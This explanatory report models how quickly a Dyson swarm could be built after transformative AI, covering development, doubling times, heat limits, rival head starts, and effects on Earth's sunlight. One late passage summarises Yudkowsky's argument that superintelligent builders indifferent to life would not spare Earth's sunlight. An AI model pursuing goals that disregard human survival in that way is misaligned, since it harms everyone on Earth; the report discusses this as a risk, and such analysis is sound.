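JS Denain and Anson Ho gave their own view in the "missing half" essay, which Epoch AI published in July 2026. They divide the usual argument for rapid technological change into two claims. The first is that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research, which they find quite plausible. The second is that enough highly capable AIs could then build almost anything within a couple of years. The second claim assumes that a shortage of skilled workers is the main thing holding technology back, and they think hardly anyone has tested that assumption. Some technologies are harder to develop than others however good the researchers are, as a nuclear weapon is harder than an axe.

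They propose a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself and launches the copies onward.
2. State what the AI can do. For example, each AI might replace one remote worker and need one H100, a chip used in data centres. The assumptions could also cover how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
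3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Denain and Ho then answer three objections. One is that researchers have already done this. They reply that most have studied economic growth instead, which doesn't show when a particular technology will arrive. A hundredfold rise in GDP, for example, might or might not include a Dyson swarm.

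Others object that the future is too uncertain to predict. Besides Tsiolkovsky's rockets, Denain and Ho cite the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who described, about 19 years before it was done, how three satellites fixed above the equator could relay signals around the world. They add that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than predicting when it will arrive, but a forecast of the type II level needs that date.

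Critics also say that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho suggest modelling something weaker, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If these could develop nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. A negative result would not show that smarter AIs would also fail. Denain and Ho accept this, but say such a result would at least show which abilities the debate depends on.

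Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how soon after transformative AI a Dyson swarm could be built. Armstrong and Sandberg assume full automation but leave out the time needed to develop it, and Binder's work does not extend beyond Earth's atmosphere.

### A model with four terms

The time from transformative AI to a finished swarm can be written as:

total = D + S + nT + F

D is the development time, which ends when a working seed is ready to leave Earth. S is the time needed to deliver the seed and set it up. The seed's power then doubles n times, and each doubling takes T. F is the time spent in a final period when heat or transport limits growth.

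If the seed has one gigawatt (10^9 W) of power, it must double about 58 times to match the Sun's output, which is 3.8 × 10^17 times larger. On Mercury, waste heat would interrupt the last few doublings, because at 1,000 K the launchers could lift only about 1.5 × 10^19 kilograms a year. A complete swarm near Mercury, made of film weighing 8 grams per square meter, would weigh about 3.4 × 10^20 kilograms.

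A swarm that doubled every year would reach the heat limit at 6% of its full size, and lifting the remaining material would take almost 22 years. A swarm that doubled every month would reach the limit at 0.5% of its full size, because it would need far more new material each year relative to its size. The table includes one year for delivery and no time for development.

| Doubling time | Doubling stage | Final stretch | Total for the whole Sun | Total for 1% of the Sun |
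|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 54 years | 22 years | 77 years | 53 years |
| 3 months | 13 years | 23 years | 37 years | 14 years |
| 1 month | 4 years | 23 years | 28 years | 5 years |

At one doubling a year, copying takes most of the time. At the two faster rates, the final stretch takes longer than everything else combined, so cutting the doubling time from three months to one month saves only nine of the 37 years.

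The length of the final stretch depends heavily on the weight of the collectors. In the monthly case, film weighing 2 grams per square metre would cut the total from 28 years to 11, and collectors weighing 100 grams per square metre would raise it to about 290. If the builders avoided the heat limit altogether, perhaps by mining asteroids, the totals for the whole Sun would be 59, 16 and 6 years. Those figures leave out the trip from the asteroid belt, which could lengthen each doubling.

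A swarm that caught 1% of the sunlight would rate 1.86 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale. The table shows that it would be finished 23 or 24 years sooner in every case. It would need 6.6 fewer doublings, but that accounts for less than seven of those years even in the slowest case. Most of the saving comes from finishing before the heat limit made much difference. Even with 100-gram collectors, the monthly case would reach 1% in about eight years. Predictions of type II within a decade of transformative AI are therefore much more plausible if 1% counts.

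These totals all exclude development time. Development would have to take most of a century to outweigh the other terms in the yearly case, but only more than about five years in the monthly case with a target of 1%.

Converting these totals into dates requires a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects AI to beat all humans at any job by around 2033. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work will exist by 2034. Starting from 2033, the fastest case would reach 1% of the Sun's output in about 2038 with no development time, or in 2048 with ten years of development.

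### Would AI shorten development?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, contains one of the most detailed arguments that AI would compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They estimate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, and they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, which is about 1,000 times the higher requirement.

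The allowance for experiments is a guess, however, and it treats them as something that more thinking can replace. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons why experiments might not hold progress back much:

- Progress as a whole depends on the average across fields, so mathematics and computing could race ahead while slower fields lagged.
- AI could spend millions of years' worth of thought on designing each experiment and analysing the results.
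- AI researchers could train for far longer than a human lifetime and combine expertise from many fields.

The point about averages doesn't help with a Dyson swarm, because a seed needs every part to work and so can't be ready until its slowest technology is. Better experiments and broader expertise are more relevant because they could reduce the number of attempts needed, though each attempt would still take time to build and test.

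Building and testing a self-copying factory could take years even if AI designs each prototype in an afternoon. Suppose engineers need ten successive prototypes, because each one reveals faults that nobody could have found earlier. If each takes six months to build and six months to test, development takes ten years. If they need three prototypes, and each takes three months to build and test, it takes nine months. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated how many rounds of prototyping a real factory would need. A thousand laboratories could test a thousand variants in each round, which would probably reduce the number of rounds but wouldn't shorten any of them.

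Development time also depends on the doubling time, because engineers have to wait for at least two replications to show that a factory's copies can themselves make copies. That takes two years if each replication takes a year, but two months if each takes a month. A short D and a short T would therefore tend to occur together.

Another step is testing in a pilot plant, which chemical engineers usually build between the laboratory and the full-size plant because heat and material flow differently at larger scales. Simulation could replace some pilot plants, but engineers would trust it less for processes nobody has run before, such as refining Mercury's rock in a vacuum.

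One participant in the online discussions argued that even a superintelligence has no hands, so people would first have to build the factories that make the tools for the next factories. He thought the Manhattan Project would still have taken about four years if its engineers had started with complete plans for the bomb. That figure is too high, since the real project took about three years, but he is right that much of the time went into building plants. Another sceptic compared the gap between today's research on space manufacturing and a self-copying factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery factory. He accepted that an effort larger than the Apollo programme could close the gap faster.

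The argument about manual labor becomes weaker once robots are common, and transformative AI as defined here can do physical work. The argument applies to the years before that, when AI can already do the thinking in offices and laboratories but people still do most of the building. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

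Alexander estimates a closely related gap, the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge work and AI that could produce a century of technology in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance of less than two years, 50% of less than ten and 75% of less than fifty. His main reason for expecting a longer gap is that inventors usually need to see one generation of technology in wide use before they can work out the next. If each generation took more than a year to spread, nobody could fit a hundred of them into a year. Against this, he points out that progress is already many times faster than in 4000 BC.

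His range seems more realistic than Cotra's estimate of a year or two because it allows for both fast and slow outcomes. But it doesn't give a value for D, because nobody knows whether a self-copying factory on Mercury is fifty years or three centuries away at the present rate of progress.

### Delivery, doubling and the final stretch

Abundant AI thinking would help least with delivering the seed factory to Mercury. At the ratio of mass to power in NASA's 1980 lunar design, a one-gigawatt seed would weigh about 59,000 tonnes, and landing it with hydrogen engines would take more than half a million tonnes of propellant. If copying is fast, there is little reason to send such a large seed, because the builders could send a single 100-tonne factory instead. Its 1.7 megawatts would have to double about nine times to reach one gigawatt, which would add nine years at one doubling a year but only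 nine months at one a month.

The one-year allowance covers the wait for a launch window, the trip and several months of setup. A slow route like BepiColombo's would take longer than the whole doubling stage if the industry doubled every month.

Once machines did all the work, more intelligence would help in the doubling stage and the final stretch only by improving designs, for example by making the collectors lighter.

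### Political permission

Governments could add more time than any of the engineering terms. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. A ten-year delay would triple the time to reach 1% of the Sun's output in the monthly case but add less than a fifth to the 53 years in the yearly case.

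Alexander gives a 40% chance that the two countries will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop. He thinks a good pause, which might be a slowdown rather than a complete stop, could gain 20 to 50 years. That is similar to or longer than the 28 years in the monthly case for the whole Sun.

Ordinary regulation could also slow the start. Alexander gives even odds that AI will take more than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge work to doing half of it, and he considers regulation a very strong reason to expect a long delay. His example of a successful new technology is the driverless taxi company Waymo, which regulators have delayed by only about five years. A seed factory would need far fewer customers and approvals than an AI that worked in every office, so a swarm might be delayed less. But the robots and power plants needed to build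 the seed would face the same planning rules as any others.

### Would anyone want that much power?

The doubling stage assumes that the owners reinvest nearly everything at every step. People's own consumption could hardly justify that much reinvestment, because the Sun's output, shared among 8 billion people, would give each person more than 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses today. Even 1% of the Sun's output would give each person more than 20 times humanity's current use.

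Demand on this scale would have to come from computing, rivalry or something else beyond household needs. Christiano expects economic and military competition between groups of people to continue, with AI doing more and more of the work on their behalf. Each group might then keep building because its rivals did. If they agreed to stop at a thousand times present power use, growth would end after about ten doublings, and they would not build a Dyson swarm.

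Large projects don't necessarily require the whole Sun either. The six hours in Armstrong and Sandberg's title is roughly how long it would take to launch their probes to other galaxies using the Sun's full output. A swarm that caught 1% of the sunlight could supply the same energy in 25 days, so anyone willing to wait that long would have little reason to capture the rest.

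## What would change if the ceiling were reached within decades?

If industry captured the Sun's full output within decades, energy use would grow faster than ever before and then almost stop growing. The builders might gain lasting power over everyone else, and they would decide how much sunlight reached Earth. Some of these changes would not happen if the slower estimates of the swarm's growth are right.

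### The last ten doublings

A swarm that catches 0.1% of the Sun's light needs ten more doublings to catch all of it, because 2^10 is 1,024. At 0.1%, an evenly spread swarm would dim the sunlight on Earth by about as much as the Sun's 11-year cycle does, and few people would notice the change without instruments. The swarm would be complete ten years later if it doubled every year, or ten months later if it doubled every month. At the average growth rate of the past 75 years, ten doublings would take about 290 years.

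The writer on space governance who expects construction to take 20 to 60 years says that builders with 0.1% of a swarm are at least 80% of the way to finishing. This is right for Armstrong and Sandberg's plan if growth stays exponential, since 45 of its 55 doublings come before that point. The writer also says that 0.1% of a swarm would produce 700 million times as much energy as people use now. That figure is too low, because 0.1% of a swarm would catch 19 billion times present use and deliver about 6 billion times if it converted a third of the light.

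Waste heat on Mercury would slow the last doublings. With one doubling a month and film weighing 8 grams per square metre, the swarm would be 0.1% complete after about five years and take another 23 to finish. Everyone else would then have decades to respond instead of months.

### Why other stars can't keep the growth going

Once the swarm caught all the Sun's light, the next doubling would require an equal amount of light from other stars. The nearest, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away, according to *On Eating the Sun*, an essay about using the Sun's matter for computing. An industry that had been doubling every year would have to wait more than four years for its first machines to arrive there, even if they travelled at almost the speed of light.

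Later doublings would be slower still. Machines that spread in every direction reach a sphere of radius X, whose volume grows with the cube of X. If the edge moves at the speed of light, c, the volume grows at a rate of 3c/X, which falls as X increases. Exponential growth at rate r can therefore continue only until:

X = 3c / r

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use this limit to estimate when energy use would have to slow down. The table uses their equations, in which the starlight is spread evenly through space. The last row uses a faster rate than any they considered.

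| Growth of energy use | Largest radius | Time between using all the Sun's light and reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 300 light-years | 1,300 years |
| 15% a year | 20 light-years | 33 years |
| One doubling a year | 4.3 light-years | About 5 months |

In the last row, the limit lies almost exactly at the nearest star, so in practice growth would stall as soon as the swarm was complete. Slower growth could continue for centuries among the stars.

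Reaching Type III, the power of a whole galaxy, would take about 37 more doublings after capturing the Sun's full output. Machines would need tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy, so these doublings would take far longer than the 44 needed to reach the Sun's output, even if those 44 took a century or two.

Dismantling the Sun and fusing its hydrogen in reactors could postpone the end of growth. Using up all the hydrogen in 1,000 years would yield about 70 million times the Sun's present output, which is only 26 more doublings.

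What happens to a civilisation at the limit is less certain. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes a 2002 argument by McInnes that a civilisation in this "light cage" must either collapse or deliberately hold its growth down. The paper rejects that conclusion because the geometry alone would still let a civilisation expand with the cube of time. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) concludes only that growth in energy use must fall.

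*Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) argues that growth will stop much earlier, because six decades of data don't fit unlimited exponential growth. But those data come from an economy that needed workers, so they may not apply to self-replicating industry.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two rivals start with equal seeds and have the same doubling time, T. If one starts L years earlier, it will be 2^(L/T) times as large as the other while both keep doubling. The table shows how they would divide the sunlight if the leader started one year earlier and both kept doubling until together they captured all of it.

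| Doubling time | Leader's size relative to the rival | Leader's share of the sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 29 years | 1.02 times | 51% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |

The writer on space governance fears that a single company or country could use an early lead to control humanity's future. In the writer's example, the leader spends $500 million on the first collectors, and a rival who starts four years later has to spend $40 billion, 80 times as much, to catch up. A rival who starts after five years has to spend 150 times as much. At the growth rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the multiples are about 50 and 140, so the rival who starts four years later would need about $25 billion. The writer also describes a leader with five times as much energy as its rival near the end of construction, which would take a lead of about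 20 months at the same growth rate.

A leader could also shade its rival's collectors by placing its own between them and the Sun. At half the rival's distance from the Sun, it could cast the same shadow with a quarter of the area. The rival could then move closer still, and the writer expects this race to favour the side with the most heat-tolerant collectors.

The heat limit on mining would make a head start much less valuable. With 8-gram film, a leader that had reached the limit on Mercury could add only about 4% of a complete swarm each year. If a rival could lift material from asteroids equally fast, a one-year lead would give the leader only about 52% of the sunlight, even if both had been doubling every month. But a leader thousands of times larger than its rival for a year might use that time to attack.

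### Would rivals wait?

Kokotajlo replied that a one-year gap would be decisive, so rivals with the same technology would not allow one. Waiting a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century. This objection is strong if several countries can build self-copying factories, because they would presumably all start as soon as they could, but it doesn't apply if only one country has the technology.

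A weaker country could overtake its rivals by investing in space first if they were too busy competing on Earth to do the same. That seems possible early on, but it becomes less likely once the rivals can see the new industry growing.

A leader might also prevent others from starting. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss whether the United States could keep its rivals out of space. SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. Rivals could fight back by jamming or hacking spacecraft, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. Davidson and Parrack also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to develop the ability to do so but refrain from using it.

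A lead in launch capacity alone would not keep rivals out, because a self-copying industry can grow from a small initial factory. Landing a 100-tonne factory on Mercury would take roughly 1,000 tonnes of propellant. If Starship carried the 10 million tons a year that Musk predicts, and that were 99% of the world's capacity, rivals could still launch about 100,000 tons a year. To keep them out, the leader would have to stop their rockets from flying or destroy their factories.

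Secrecy could create a gap without force. The writer suggests that builders might pose as asteroid miners, work on the far side of the Sun or keep their thin collectors edge-on to Earth, but gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then only briefly. A critic in the same discussion replied that the necessary research would be "the opposite of discreet" because it would be larger than the Apollo programme.

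The critic's doubt is reasonable, and heat would make secrecy even harder once mining grew. If Mercury's surface reached 1,000 K, it would give off about 25 times as much power as the planet receives from the Sun, mostly as infrared, and would be hard to miss with telescopes. The critic also doubts that one group could stay dominant forever, because sending power between planets is difficult and radiation damages equipment.

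### Growth on Earth might decide it first

In the same discussion, Davidson guessed that one country could become dominant through growth on Earth, in which case a race to build a swarm might add little. He sets out the reasoning in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the largest economy grows fastest and its share keeps rising. His illustration uses this equation:

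Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60% of world output and stops trading with the rest. By the time its output has grown 100-fold, the others' output has grown less than threefold and is only 2% of the total. Earth has room for that much growth, since a 100-fold increase is fewer than seven doublings.

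The equation also requires the leading group to grow 100 times faster at the end than at the start. If growth never accelerated and the doubling time stayed at a year, the shares would remain 60% and 40% however large both economies became, and Davidson's reply would fail.

He considers the spread of technology the best objection to his argument, because followers can copy what the leader had to invent. He expects American AI companies to sell their services to factories abroad, where most of the world's machines and workers are, so many of the new robots would be built outside the United States. An online commenter on the essay replied that ideas leak at an ordinary human pace, which would be too slow if the leader were advancing 100 times faster than normal. That is plausible for doubling times of weeks, but if each doubling took a year or more, rivals would have years to copy the leader.

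Davidson thinks seizing resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. On Earth, a leader would eventually run out of improvements to make and the others would catch up, but they could not do so if the leader had already taken most of the Sun's energy. However, a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the sunlight, so the race for sunlight would create a new advantage only if a small lead brought a much larger share.

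### How dark would Earth get?

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block all direct sunlight to Earth unless its builders left a gap. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, about 98% of the collectors would begin operating in the last four years, so Earth would lose nearly all its daylight in that time. A swarm that stopped at 1% of completion would dim the Sun by about 1% and cool Earth by at most about 0.7 K before feedbacks.

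Earth would not necessarily freeze if the swarm blocked its sunlight. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* explains that when a swarm uses its power for computing, all the energy leaves again as heat, so the temperature of its outer surface depends only on the star's output and the swarm's size. Earth would then receive as much energy as before, but as infrared from collectors at about 360°C, too cool to glow visibly.

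If Earth absorbed all that infrared, it would settle at about 5°C, compared with today's surface average of about 15°C. If a third of the Sun's energy left the solar system in beams or fast probes, Earth would settle at about −22°C. These are rough estimates, because the atmosphere would absorb much of the infrared before it reached the ground.

*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) warns that a Dyson sphere would reduce the energy reaching Earth's surface and make other life much less likely to survive. Life would still be in danger even if the total energy stayed the same, because plants and algae need visible light.

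### Leaving a gap for Earth

An online essay on animal welfare suggests leaving an empty band around the swarm so that nothing passes between Earth and the Sun. At Mercury's distance, the band would be about 4,900 kilometres wide and take up 4 × 10^-5 of the swarm's area. But this treats the Sun as a point. Because the Sun is 1.4 million kilometres across, Earth would receive less than 1% of its normal sunlight through a band that narrow.

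The gap must be about 858,000 kilometres wide for light from the whole Sun to reach the whole Earth. A band that wide would still take up only about 0.7% of the area.

Orbiting collectors could not keep such a band empty, because every orbit around the Sun either crosses the plane of Earth's orbit or lies in it. Only hovering foils could stay out of the band permanently. Orbiting collectors could instead turn edge-on whenever they passed between Earth and the Sun. This would require only a round gap that follows Earth and covers about 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere. Each collector would be edge-on for an average of about seven minutes a year, but the collectors would have to keep turning reliably for as long as the swarm existed.

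The builders might not leave Earth its sunlight even if doing so meant giving up very little energy. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky considers AI systems far more capable than people. He calculates that sparing Earth's sunlight would take 4.5 × 10^-10 of their energy income, and compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion.

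Yudkowsky's $77 figure counts only the light that strikes Earth. The round gap would let through about 30,000 times as much light, equivalent to $2.3 million of Arnault's fortune, unless collectors farther out caught the light that missed Earth. His argument still holds, because builders who cared nothing for life on Earth would have no reason to give up even the smaller amount. But builders who cared a little could easily spare either amount.

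If people controlled the project, they would have a strong reason to keep sunlight reaching Earth. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* argues that under any vaguely democratic system, most people would probably want to keep living on Earth. The commenter was objecting to dismantling the Sun, but the same reasoning applies to blocking its light.

### Swarms beyond Earth's orbit

A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but its collectors would radiate heat inwards and warm the planet. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports Peters's estimate that a complete swarm there would warm Earth by 140 K.

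A simple heat balance gives a similar answer for a swarm just beyond Earth. Earth now absorbs an average of about 240 watts per square metre of its surface. Panels that sent away a fifth of the sunlight as power would add about 1,090 watts per square metre from all sides. To radiate 5.6 times as much heat as it does now, Earth would have to warm by about 137 K.

Peters therefore proposes the partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance, which would warm Earth by less than 3 K. According to pv magazine, its panels would cover 22% of the sphere. If they radiated heat equally from both faces, the same heat balance would give about 7 K of warming. To keep the warming below 3 K, the panels would have to radiate roughly four-fifths of their waste heat outwards.
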